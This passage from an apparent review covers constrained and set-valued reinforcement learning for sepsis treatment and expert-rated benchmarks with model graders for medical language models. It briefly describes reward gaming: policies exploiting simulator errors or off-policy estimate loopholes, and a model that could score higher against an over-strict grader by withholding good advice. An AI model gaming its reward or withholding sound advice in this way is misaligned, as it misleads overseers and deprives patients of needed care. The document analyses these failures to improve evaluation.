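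Over 1,000 patients, A would treat about 444 and break the rule 44 times, while B would treat the other 556 and break it about six times, which adds up to the 50 violations the limit allows. If the rule concerns leaving collapsing blood pressure untreated, the limit allows up to 50 cases of something experts said should never happen. Using B for everyone would have meant only ten violations. The algorithm accepts 40 more because using A for some patients raises the average return by 4.4 points, and violations within the limit carry no penalty.

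An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed among patients. It would be the same if 50 patients had one violation each or if five had ten each, perhaps because those five share a condition that the state leaves out. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* instead limits the probability that a patient ever leaves the safe region, including between decisions. At a limit of 5%, 50 patients in 1,000 could still leave it, and the limit doesn't restrict how often or how badly they do so.

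Setting κ to zero would turn the limit into a block. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if no patient suffers a violation. In the example, neither policy would qualify. Chemingui and colleagues report that most offline methods can't handle very small limits, and that one method that produces safe policies earns low rewards.

### Estimating the cost from records

An offline program can't count a new policy's violations by trying it out. For a rule about actions, the cost of a single step is easy to compute, because a team can apply the test to any state and dose. The records have to show how often the policy will bring patients into states where the rule applies. A common approach is to learn a cost value in the same way as an action value, but following the policy instead of taking a maximum:

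Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′)) − Q_c(s, a) ]

When the policy's doses differ from the doctors', there are few records of what happens next, so the estimate of expected harm can be far off. If the estimate is too low, the policy can appear to meet the limit on harm while exceeding it.

Chemingui and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods often need a new estimate each time they adjust λ, so errors can build up across rounds. Training may then oscillate or settle on a policy so cautious that it gets almost no reward. Their practical version avoids a separate evaluation in each round by choosing among a few fixed values of λ. On standard benchmark tasks, two values worked well, and using more than five added little.

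Small limits are also hard to verify. If a team finds 100 past patients whose doctors did exactly what the policy would have done, and sees no violations among them, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is enough evidence for a limit of 5% but not 1%.

Discounting adds a smaller error. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) reconstructs the undiscounted total because discounted costs misstate how much harm a policy does. If every violation came three days into a stay, a discounted limit of 0.05 with γ = 0.99 would allow an undiscounted total of 0.06. Kalweit and colleagues avoid the problem by counting costs over a fixed number of future steps without discounting. In their driving example, a car must make fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. An expert can also judge this kind of limit much more easily than a discounted sum.

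### Oxygen and urine limits in sepsis

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, applied such limits to 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Their program chose a volume of fluid and a vasopressor dose every four hours. Two limits on the patient's condition required oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour.

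Another limit guarded against unfamiliar situations. The program estimated how densely the records covered each combination of state and dose, flagged the sparsest combinations, and limited how often the policy was expected to reach them. This limit covers states as well as doses, which matters because a series of familiar doses can still lead to a state that no record resembles. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, instead lowers the estimated value of doses that are missing from the records. Unlike a shield, the limit works only during training, so it makes unfamiliar combinations unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

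Yan and colleagues tested the policies in a model that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar cases in the records.

| Policy | Estimated deaths | Decisions close to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.32% | – |
| Guard and clinical limits | 1.38% | 54.9% |
| Guard only | 2.32% | 57.1% |
| Clinical limits only | no usable estimate | 0.004% |
| Neither | no usable estimate | 0.004% |

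Without the guard, the policies barely resembled medical practice. With the guard and both clinical limits, they produced 49.8% fewer unsafe oxygen readings and 19.6% fewer unsafe urine readings than the clinicians did. The guard alone cut unsafe urine readings by 19.0%, so the clinical limits added very little to that reduction. About half of the unsafe oxygen readings remained, which is allowed because the limit applies to the average.

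The 78% fall in estimated deaths is hard to believe after three large trials that found no clear difference between strategies, and it is probably due more to the model than to the treatment. Yan and colleagues trained and scored the policy in the same kind of nearest-neighbour model, so a modelling error that the policy learned to exploit would also improve its score.

Another doubt is that the 13 features the program used to describe each patient did not include blood pressure or lactate. It was therefore dosing a drug meant to raise blood pressure without using blood pressure as an input. It also could not have checked any of the four York scenarios, which all depend on MAP.

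The limits could even encourage an action that experts agree is harmful. One of the scores that Yan and colleagues use counts a policy's decision to increase treatment as appropriate if it responds to low oxygen or low urine output. But more fluid can lower an overloaded patient's oxygen further, and a limit on low urine output could lead a program to break scenario D for the same reason that many doctors seem to have done so.

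The guard can't replace a list of agreed harms either. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated so often, contrary to scenario A, that a guard would probably accept this as familiar practice. A guard in 1980 would have excluded beta-blockers for heart failure, which were unfamiliar but beneficial. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious approach may prevent the discovery of better treatments.

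### When rules conflict

Several blocks together can forbid every action. The four York scenarios can't do this, because each rules out only extreme doses and no more than two can apply to the same patient. But suppose a hospital added a rule against giving any fluid to patients with fluid on the lungs. If such a patient had a MAP of 50 and a CVP of 4, scenario C would forbid the five dose combinations without fluid, and the new rule would forbid the other 20.

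A team has to plan for rules that together block every action, in training as well as at the bedside. Programmers often mask an action by giving it a huge negative value. If all 25 combinations get that value, the maximum over them is also hugely negative, and the update passes it back to every earlier dose that might lead to the conflict. A rare conflict between two rules could then distort the treatment of many patients who never encounter it.

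A program that advises doctors can respond by showing the doctor both rules and making no recommendation. The team can then give the case to the panel as a new scenario. A self-driving car at speed can't avoid deciding in this way, because staying on its current course is also a choice.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the company nuTonomy dealt with this in its cars. They assume that a car may have to break some rule and should then do the least harm, so each rule returns a degree of violation, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the energy transferred to human bodies in a crash. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order that can be incomplete.

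One rule can outrank another, the two can rank equally, or they can have no defined order. For example, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats avoiding collisions as clearly more important than using turn signals correctly, but sets no order between the safety of property and the safety of animals. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that the usual weighted sum of goals corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank.

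In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle blocking its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out over the lane line by a shorter or longer route. The rule to get past the obstacle ranks above the rules to keep clear of it and to stay in the lane, and the rule to take a short route ranks lowest. All three ways past therefore beat stopping, and the shorter swing beats the longer one. But squeezing past breaks the clearance rule and swinging out breaks the lane rule. Neither of those rules has priority over the other, so the rulebook doesn't determine which of the two is better.

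The car still has to choose, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. These additions can change what the car does. In one test, the planning software received false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities involving safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. They consider every priority below human safety open to discussion. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

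Abouelazm and colleagues' results suggest that a program can learn from an incomplete ranking. Their rankings put safety first and progress and comfort last. In the incomplete version, neither keeping a safe distance from other vehicles nor staying in the lane ranked above the other. When training followed the ranking, the car succeeded about as often with the incomplete version as with the complete one (64.2% against 63.7% in the heaviest traffic), and both did much better than a standard weighted-sum method (43.4%). The car still collided in about a third of its runs, even though safety ranked first.

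A sepsis team could build a similar rulebook, with the agreed harms at the top and no order between sparing fluid and sparing vasopressors.

### Penalty, block or limit

Whether to block an action, limit expected harm, or add a penalty depends on what the experts agreed about. Blocking suits a specific action that nearly all of them reject, once the rule includes the exceptions. A limit suits a bad result that no dose can reliably prevent. A penalty makes sense where strong evidence should be able to override the rule. A team can also combine them, for example by blocking the decision to leave low blood pressure untreated while limiting the time patients spend with low oxygen.

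| Method | Guarantee | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None, though violations become less attractive | Recorded violations, and a price for each | An overestimated benefit outweighs the penalty |
| Block | The program never recommends a forbidden action, provided the measurements are right and a permitted action exists | The measurements in the rule, at the moment of decision | A wrong rule or a false reading leaves no way round, or a filter hides a policy that hasn't learned the rules |
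| Limit | Average harm stays within the limit, provided the estimates are right | Enough records to predict how often the policy will cause harm | The policy uses up the whole allowance, possibly on a few patients, or exceeds it because the estimates are too low |

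## Inferring limits from past decisions and leaving disputed choices open

Someone has to write down the harms before penalties, blocks or limits can be used. A panel can rate about 2,000 scenarios at most, and doctors observe some limits so routinely that nobody would think to list them. Records of doctors' past decisions may still show these limits. If doctors almost never raise a vasopressor from zero to the highest dose in one step, even though this would raise blood pressure fastest, they probably have a reason.

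### Learning a cost from what doctors avoided

Inverse reinforcement learning works out from an expert's decisions what reward the expert was pursuing. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse constraint learning, which takes the reward as known and works out what limit the expert was respecting. When the method also trains a policy, researchers usually call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It needs records of expert decisions, a reward, and some way of seeing what a program would do if it pursued that reward. Training then alternates between two steps:

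1. Train a policy π to maximise the reward without incurring more of the current cost *c* than the experts did.
2. Replace *c* with the cost that best separates the policy from the experts:

ĉ = argmax [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

J(π, c) is the total cost that π incurs, and π_E is the experts' policy. The paper assigns costs to states, but the same comparison works for actions.

Suppose a policy is rewarded for raising mean arterial pressure to 65 mmHg quickly. Trained without restrictions, it jumps straight to the highest vasopressor dose in 30% of patients, while doctors do so in 3%. With a penalty of 1 for such a jump, the policy's average penalty is 0.27 higher than the doctors'. With the same penalty on moderate doses, which the policy gives to 40% of patients and doctors give to 60%, it would be 0.20 lower. The algorithm therefore penalizes jumps, retrains the policy so that it jumps in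 no more than 3% of patients, and looks for the next difference.

The inferred limits depend heavily on the reward. If doctors avoid a treatment because it is expensive or keeps a nurse at the bedside, and the reward leaves this out, the algorithm will record their reluctance as a safety limit. It will also miss any harmful action that wouldn't increase the reward, since the program and the doctors will both avoid it. Records of safe treatment also show that doctors stayed within a limit, but not how close they came to it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between following expert demonstrations and pursuing higher rewards through steps that may be unsafe.

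*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* applies the idea to hospital records with a program called the Constraint Transformer. A transformer is a neural network that weighs earlier items in a sequence, so the program can consider previous doses when it evaluates the current one. A second model trained on the records generates treatment sequences that doctors did not give, because the program can't test unsafe policies on patients. The program learns a penalty that is low for the doctors' sequences and high for the generated ones, and an offline method then learns a policy that keeps this penalty low.

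The method counts the generated sequences as violations because of their source, although no expert judged them harmful. It can therefore put a promising new treatment in the same class as an overdose. It also assumes that the doctors' decisions were optimal.

The paper reports policies for sepsis and for mechanical ventilation that resemble the treatment associated with lower mortality and include fewer unsafe actions. In sepsis, however, the learned cost seems to have contributed little, since on one of the paper's measures the program scored 58.90 without any cost and 60.00 with it. The sepsis policy's vasopressor doses went no higher than 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, less than half the median of the second-highest level in the York program. That ceiling rules out overdoses and large jumps in dose, but it also keeps the policy from treating severe shock properly. The policy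 ranked last among the methods compared on one standard off-policy estimate. The evidence on ventilation also comes only from stored records.

### Staying close to recorded decisions

Other methods don't try to work out why doctors avoided an action. They only discourage the program from straying far from what the records contain. Conservative Q-learning does this by adding a term to the training loss for each recorded action *a*:

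α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all actions *a′*, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state. If the recorded dose has an estimated value of 40 and a dose that nobody gave has 60, the bracket is about 20, and training lowers the 60 and raises the 40. If the other dose has 35, the bracket is almost zero and the term has almost no effect. Yan and colleagues object that the term leads a program to imitate clinicians' preference for short-term gains.

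Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, exclude unfamiliar actions outright. An action is eligible for a patient only if the records contain a sufficiently similar patient who received it:

Eligible(x) = { a : someone took a in a recorded state within distance δ of x }

They wanted to close a loophole in a common kind of off-policy estimate, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matches the new policy. A policy can raise its score by choosing doses that none of the sickest patients received, because those patients then drop out of the estimate. In one of their examples, the best possible policy is worth 0, but a policy that exploits the loophole appears to be worth 1.

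The usual safeguard is to estimate how likely doctors were to take each action and exclude the unlikely ones. But the model that makes these estimates can give a moderate probability to a dose that no similar patient received. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill compared this probability cut-off with the use of eligible actions in a brain tumour simulator, where they could measure each policy's true value. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100, policies limited to eligible actions scored 96 and policies using the cut-off scored 77. The estimated values of the policies using the cut-off were also about 16 points too high on average.

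On MIMIC-III sepsis records the gap was much smaller, with estimated scores of 92.3 and 90.2 and overlapping confidence intervals. Both were higher than the clinicians' 81.1, but the 92.3 estimate is based on the equivalent of only 437 of the 2,995 test patients, because few patients received the doses the policy would have chosen.

In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) had far fewer records, from 78 children who had been on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They sorted the children's hourly states into 100 clusters and called an action supported in a cluster if doctors had taken it there at least five times. The policy may shift probability only among supported actions and must take unsupported ones exactly as often as the doctors did.

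For example, suppose a cluster holds 40 hours, in which doctors left the blood flow alone 30 times, raised it seven times and lowered it three times. Lowering it is unsupported, so it keeps its 7.5% probability, and the other 92.5% goes to either leaving it alone or raising it, whichever has the higher estimated value. Even if experts agreed that lowering the flow was harmful here, the policy would still lower it 7.5% of the time.

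This policy disagreed with the doctors in 20% of hours, compared with 68% for the same method without the restriction and 6% for a program that imitated the doctors. Its estimated value was between those of the other two. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combine value and agreement into a "Performance-Safety Balance Score", which measures safety by closeness to past practice. They also warn that agreement with clinicians does not establish that a policy is safe.

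### Rare, unsupported and harmful actions

An action can be rare, unsupported or agreed to be harmful without being either of the other two. It is rare if it makes up a small share of doctors' decisions in a state, while its support depends on the number of records. The first two examples below are invented, and the third is scenario A.

| Action | How often doctors took it | What experts think |
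|---|---|---|
| Rare only: vasopressor without fluid, in a very common state | 200 of 10,000 decisions (2%) | Disputed |
| Unsupported only: a moderate dose, in a state few patients reach | 3 of 4 decisions (75%) | Acceptable |
| Agreed harm only: no vasopressor and little or no fluid with a MAP below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 decisions (54%) | Harmful, according to the York clinicians |

Two hundred cases may be enough to estimate the effect of the rare action, but three are too few to estimate the effect of the usual one. Neither conservative Q-learning nor a list of eligible actions would rule out leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and an algorithm that infers limits from doctors' behaviour would probably conclude that this was allowed.

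Excess fluid is a similar problem. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, cite evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients develop fluid overload. If the doctors in the records routinely gave too much fluid, comparing a learned policy with their behaviour would not reveal the harm.

The opposite mistake affects unusual patients, such as those with a brain injury whose doctors keep their blood pressure high. If the program's states don't include the diagnosis, the data show only that a few doctors give a strong vasopressor to patients whose pressure is already above 95, while nearly all others stop the drug. The program may then infer a limit that suits most patients but is wrong for the unusual ones.

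Inferred limits are still useful as suggestions for a panel to review. The records cover thousands of combinations of state and dose, many more than a panel could rate, but an algorithm can pick out those that doctors conspicuously avoided. The panel could then judge which of these are harmful, which are merely unusual, and which depend on a diagnosis that isn't included in the state.

### Returning every dose that is nearly as good

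After a team rules out the treatments that experts agree are harmful, it still has to decide what the program should recommend where experts disagree. Most programs pick the treatment with the highest estimated value, even if another treatment's value is almost as high. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) instead train a set-valued policy, which returns every treatment whose estimated value is close to the highest and leaves the choice to the clinician, who may know about side effects or the patient's wishes.

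A clinician might choose any action in the set, so Tang and colleagues value a set by its worst member and assume that later choices will also be the worst on offer:

V^π(s) = min Q^π(s, a) over all actions a in π(s)

The policy is near-optimal if, in every state,

V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

V* is the value under the best possible policy, and ζ is the tolerance. With ζ = 0.05, a clinician who always took the worst option offered would still get at least 95% of V*.

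Small losses can add up when ordinary Q-learning is used to keep every action within 5% of the best, because the method assumes that all later choices will be the best ones. Suppose a patient needs three decisions, the best achievable score is 100, and choosing an alternative at any decision lowers the score by 4 points. Each alternative taken alone gives 96, so all three would pass. A clinician who chose the alternative every time would end with 88.

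Working backwards avoids this. At the third decision, the alternative gives 96 and passes, so the policy's guaranteed result from that point is only 96. At the second, the best action gives 96, but the alternative would give 92 and fails. The same happens at the first. The program therefore offers a choice only at the third decision, and the worst possible result is 96.

Tang and colleagues' algorithm learns this from records. It first estimates V* by Q-learning, then updates each value using the worst acceptable action in the next state:

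Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where a′ ranges over actions with Q(s′, a′) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s′)

If no action qualifies, the update uses the usual maximum. Tang and colleagues proved that the update converges to a unique near-optimal policy if rewards are never negative and the process never returns to an earlier state. The sepsis problem meets neither condition, since the reward for death is −100 and patients can relapse.

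They tested it on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using 750 states and 25 dose combinations. In each state, they allowed only doses that doctors had given there at least five times. At a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one option. Choosing at random from the set had an estimated value 8% below that of the single best policy by one method and 3% below by another. This evaluation measures the average choice rather than the worst one. Frost and colleagues also note in their review that it was entirely retrospective.

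Many of the sets made clinical sense, such as those grouping neighbouring volumes of fluid. But the program sometimes treated the highest doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were much the same either way. Another possibility is that the state mixed very sick patients who received the highest doses with healthier patients who needed neither drug. In either case, a doctor whose patient has collapsing blood pressure should not see "no treatment" listed as an equally good option.

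Healthier patients had more options on average, which Tang and colleagues attribute to treatment mattering less when a patient is stable. Part of the pattern arises because the tolerance is a percentage of the state's value. On a scale from −100 to +100, a 5% tolerance allows actions up to 4.5 points below the best in a state worth 90, but only 1 point below in a state worth 20. In a state worth −20, the threshold is −19, which even the best action fails to reach, so the program defaults to a single recommendation. The patients most likely to die therefore get the fewest options, even when their estimates are uncertain.

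### Accepted, rejected or unobserved doses

A fixed tolerance does not account for uncertainty. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues addressed this in a program with 200 states and 30 dose combinations, trained on 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They drew 100 random samples of patients, with replacement, and relearned every value from each sample. In each state, they classed a dose as *rejected* if its values were significantly lower than those of the best dose, *accepted* if they were not, and *unobserved* if it was missing from the records for that state. A chart for each patient shows the three groups in different colours as treatment proceeds.

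The unobserved label is an improvement because it shows a doctor when the program has no evidence either way. The rejections are harder to trust, because the program rejected 69.9% of the doses that doctors had actually given, or 64.0% when the reward also reflected short-term changes in the predicted risk of death.

Part of the reason may be that the statistical test treats the 100 relearned values for each dose as separate observations, although they all come from the same patients. Suppose the best dose has an average value of 0.70 and another has 0.67, and each varies by about 0.05 from sample to sample. That difference is too small to distinguish the doses reliably, and with ten samples the test would usually accept the second dose. With 100 samples it would usually reject it, even after correcting for 30 comparisons. Drawing more samples therefore makes more doses look inferior, even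 though it adds no new patients.

The values may also be biased towards less treatment, because healthier patients receive less and do better. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping patients on the features most closely related to treatment and outcome, and by including the previous 12 hours of treatment. Yet a policy of giving every patient no vasopressor and at most 100 ml of fluid per four hours still scored about as well as the doctors. That result is implausible, and the program uses the same values to determine which doses to reject.

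"Rejected" therefore means only that a dose has a lower estimated value than the best one. The label shouldn't rule out a dose the way expert agreement that it is harmful does.

### Removing the harms and listing the rest

Agreed harms and set-valued advice fit together well, provided the program removes the harms first. Consider a patient with a MAP of 50 and these invented values:

| Option | Estimated value |
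|---|---|
| No treatment (agreed harm) | 70 |
| Moderate fluid and low-dose vasopressor | 64 |
| Mainly fluid | 63 |
| Mainly vasopressor | 61.5 |
| Highest dose of both | 50 |

If the program applies the 5% tolerance first, the threshold is 66.5 and only "no treatment" qualifies. Removing that option afterwards leaves the doctor with an empty list. If the program removes "no treatment" first, the best remaining value is 64, the threshold is 60.8, and the doctor sees the three middle options. As with a mask, the program also has to remove forbidden actions before applying the tolerance to future states during training. Otherwise, a forbidden action can become the "worst acceptable" choice in a later set.

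A team then has to decide how to present the three options. Ranking them by value would put moderate fluid with a vasopressor first based on a single point, and a busy doctor may take the first item. Listing them by dose avoids suggesting a preference that the records can't support. Unobserved doses can appear separately, marked as having no estimate, unless experts agree that they are harmful.

### Whether a wide set is any use

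An intensive-care doctor already knows that a patient in shock could receive more fluid, more vasopressor or some of both, so a program that lists the same options adds nothing. Guaranteeing that the list contains the best treatment doesn't help much, because a program can meet that guarantee by listing everything. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with four treatments in which one version of the method included a best treatment 97% of the time and listed 1.5 options on average. Another version always included a best treatment but listed 3.45 options on average.

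Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues score a set of treatments by the expected outcome when a clinician chooses from it. They consider one clinician who chooses at random and another who follows doctors' past preferences among the treatments in the set. Suppose three treatments have survival rates of 80%, 78% and 50%, and doctors have chosen them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Listing all three gives 69% survival with random choice and 76% with doctors' past preferences. Dropping the third raises both to 79%. The smaller set leaves doctors to choose between two treatments with similar survival rates, but excludes the much worse one.

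Tests on real cases give the approach modest support. For 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, the program usually kept several of six hormone doses. When it was set to exclude options more readily, the high doses dropped out first, so a doctor could still choose the lowest remaining dose to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. In trauma care, where the choice was whether to give a massive transfusion, the study's preferred version listed both options for 15% of patients and recommended one for the rest. Its estimated results were close to those of the doctors, so narrow sets did not clearly improve outcomes.

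In sepsis, a wide set of options may be accurate, since the large trials didn't favour either strategy. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out that algorithms trained on the same data often give conflicting single recommendations when treatments are about equally good. But a set can also be wide because there are too few records to separate the options. A doctor could choose freely if the treatments are about equally good, but should rely on other evidence if there are too few records, so the program needs to show how many similar patients received each option.

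## Agreed judgements as rewards and tests for medical language models

A sepsis program chooses among 25 dose combinations, so a team can label every action it might take. A language model writes advice that may contain a dozen recommendations in any wording, so nobody can list every possible answer beforehand. Researchers therefore ask experts to rate many possible recommendations for each case, and then check which of them an answer contains. They can use the results to test a finished model or reward one during training.

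### Rating the possible advice for each case

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The 2026 version has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variants. Each variant changes a detail, such as the patient's medical history, in a way that specialists judged should not affect the advice.

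To find out what a model might recommend, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad advice on every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing one another's ratings, which produced 12,747 ratings in all. Their 9-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA scale with a grading of harm:

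| Rating | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Recommending the action | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | Uncertain |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Leaving the action out | Mild, moderate or severe |

A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe; otherwise it drops one level. This stops a single alarmed rater from deciding the result but, like any unanimity rule, hides some real dangers.

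The scale also merges two questions that a RAND/UCLA panel asks separately, whether an action is appropriate and whether it is necessary. In NOHARM, a model should not leave out any action rated 7 or above. Raters could mark two options as equivalent, so a model doesn't lose points for choosing one suitable antibiotic over another. But they had no rating for a test that is appropriate but not necessary.

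### What 95.5% agreement leaves out

Wu and colleagues count ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. The physicians met this standard on 95.5% of the options rated appropriate or inappropriate. This figure excludes the uncertain options, where disagreement is probably most common.

The choice of cases also favoured agreement. A case entered the test only if all its specialist reviewers independently approved both the case and the recommended advice, and in 61% of cases the researchers first made small changes to the advice or added missing details. The 95.5% therefore measures specialists' agreement about fairly clear options in cases that other specialists had already approved, rather than their agreement about consultations in general.

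This selection is reasonable for a test, since it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for taking one side of a real dispute. Uncertain options still have a small effect on the main score, however. That score is the F1, which combines precision (how much of the advice experts rated appropriate) with recall (how much of the appropriate advice the answer included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

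Mild, moderate and severe options have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain ones have a weight of one-third. If an answer recommends three actions rated 7 and three uncertain ones, its precision is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. The model loses a quarter of its precision for recommending actions on which experts reached no verdict. The researchers chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, so the 24-to-1 ratio isn't a clinical judgement about how severe harms compare with mild ones.

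### Most of the severe errors were omissions

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. All the models did worse when irrelevant details changed. The researchers ran most of these tests in May and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

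Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing. Its advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's, even though it could never break a rule against a harmful action.

A list of forbidden acts would therefore miss most of the harm that NOHARM counts. If omissions cause 80% of the weakest system's severe cases, removing every harmful recommendation from its answers would reduce the rate of severe harm only from 24.6% to about 20%. Preventing the rest requires a list of what each patient needs. The York team could write a rule for a missing dose because there were only two treatments to check. The referrals, blood tests and warnings needed vary from case to case, so experts have to specify them for each patient.

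The share of omissions depends on how complete an answer has to be. The automated grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model, or a doctor, might reasonably leave to the physician who asked the question. The rates assume that someone follows the advice exactly and does nothing more. The scoring may also undercount errors of commission, because a dangerous recommendation can't lower the score if it matches none of the listed options.

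### Physicians working with a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers scored all 606 plans using the same ratings and automated grader.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though the researchers describe the gains as modest. Assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Some physicians never used the model they were offered. Those who used AI had a larger advantage, but they may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

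The chat records show that physicians who used the model sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans, which may explain the modest gains. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added everything the model recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model's advice.

That calculation favours long plans, because most of the available points come from actions the physicians had left out. Some physicians may have overlooked good advice, while others may have decided it wasn't needed, and the score can't distinguish between the two. The untreated low blood pressure in the York data posed the same problem. The study measured the quality of written plans and involved no patients. It also did not plant unsafe advice, as simulated intensive-care studies have done, so it gives little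 indication of whether physicians would notice a dangerous recommendation.

### Graders that match and graders that judge

Paying physicians to read every answer from every model would be too expensive, so Wu and colleagues use language models as graders. One model finds the recommendations in an answer and matches them to the rated options, and another checks the result. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, the grader agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians.

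A kappa of 0.80 is good agreement, but the task is narrow. The grader decides only whether an answer contains a particular action. Physicians have already decided how harmful that action is, so the kappa doesn't show that a model can judge harm as well as a physician.

Models agree much less when they judge harm themselves. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The strictest model's average score was more than twice that of the most lenient model, which had also written the answers. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an earlier study by Nasser in which agreement between model graders was only 0.042 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

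Some results look better. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which five open models matched human safety ratings 68% to 99% of the time. But raw agreement can be high simply because most answers are safe, and an average can hide very different mistakes:

- In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the upper throat, the main grader agreed with physicians on 70.5% of criteria. It recognised only 51.8% of those that physicians said applied, some of which described errors.
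- In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the grader caught every answer that most physicians considered unsafe. But it called 44% of answers unsafe, while the physicians' majority did so for 6.7%, so only 15% of its warnings were right.

The second grader could screen answers for a physician to review, though it would raise many false alarms. Using it as a reward would be harmful, because a model could score higher by avoiding good advice. The first grader would miss many errors in either role.

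Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of the five scores, which reduces the influence of a single unusual score. The median can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share, and neither can a vote among nine doctors who have learned the same error. Increasing agreement among the graders doesn't solve this either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer wording of the criteria increased agreement among model graders but not their agreement with humans.

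Simple rules can help catch omissions. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers put errors into the work of programs that act on electronic health records. The original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the program had skipped a required laboratory check. Language models combined with a rule-based checker that could see the full record caught 97% of the errors.

### What physicians agreed on in HealthBench

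NOHARM starts from ratings of particular actions, whereas HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians to grade answers in about 5,000 health conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" cover behaviour that physicians agreed was important in many conversations, such as telling a user clearly to seek emergency care. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion form a subset called HealthBench Consensus.

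Physicians agree on a criterion more easily than on whether an answer meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians who applied the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they judged a criterion met 77% of the time, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their 77.5% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

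Missing information seems to be part of the reason physicians disagree. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was unclear, but in only 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Some may have been picturing different patients, as on a RAND/UCLA panel. More detailed conversations should help physicians agree, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing or unclear information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

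In many of these cases, a grader therefore cannot strictly agree with the physicians as a group. Nearly all the cases had only two physician graders, so when the two disagreed, there was no majority for a model to match.

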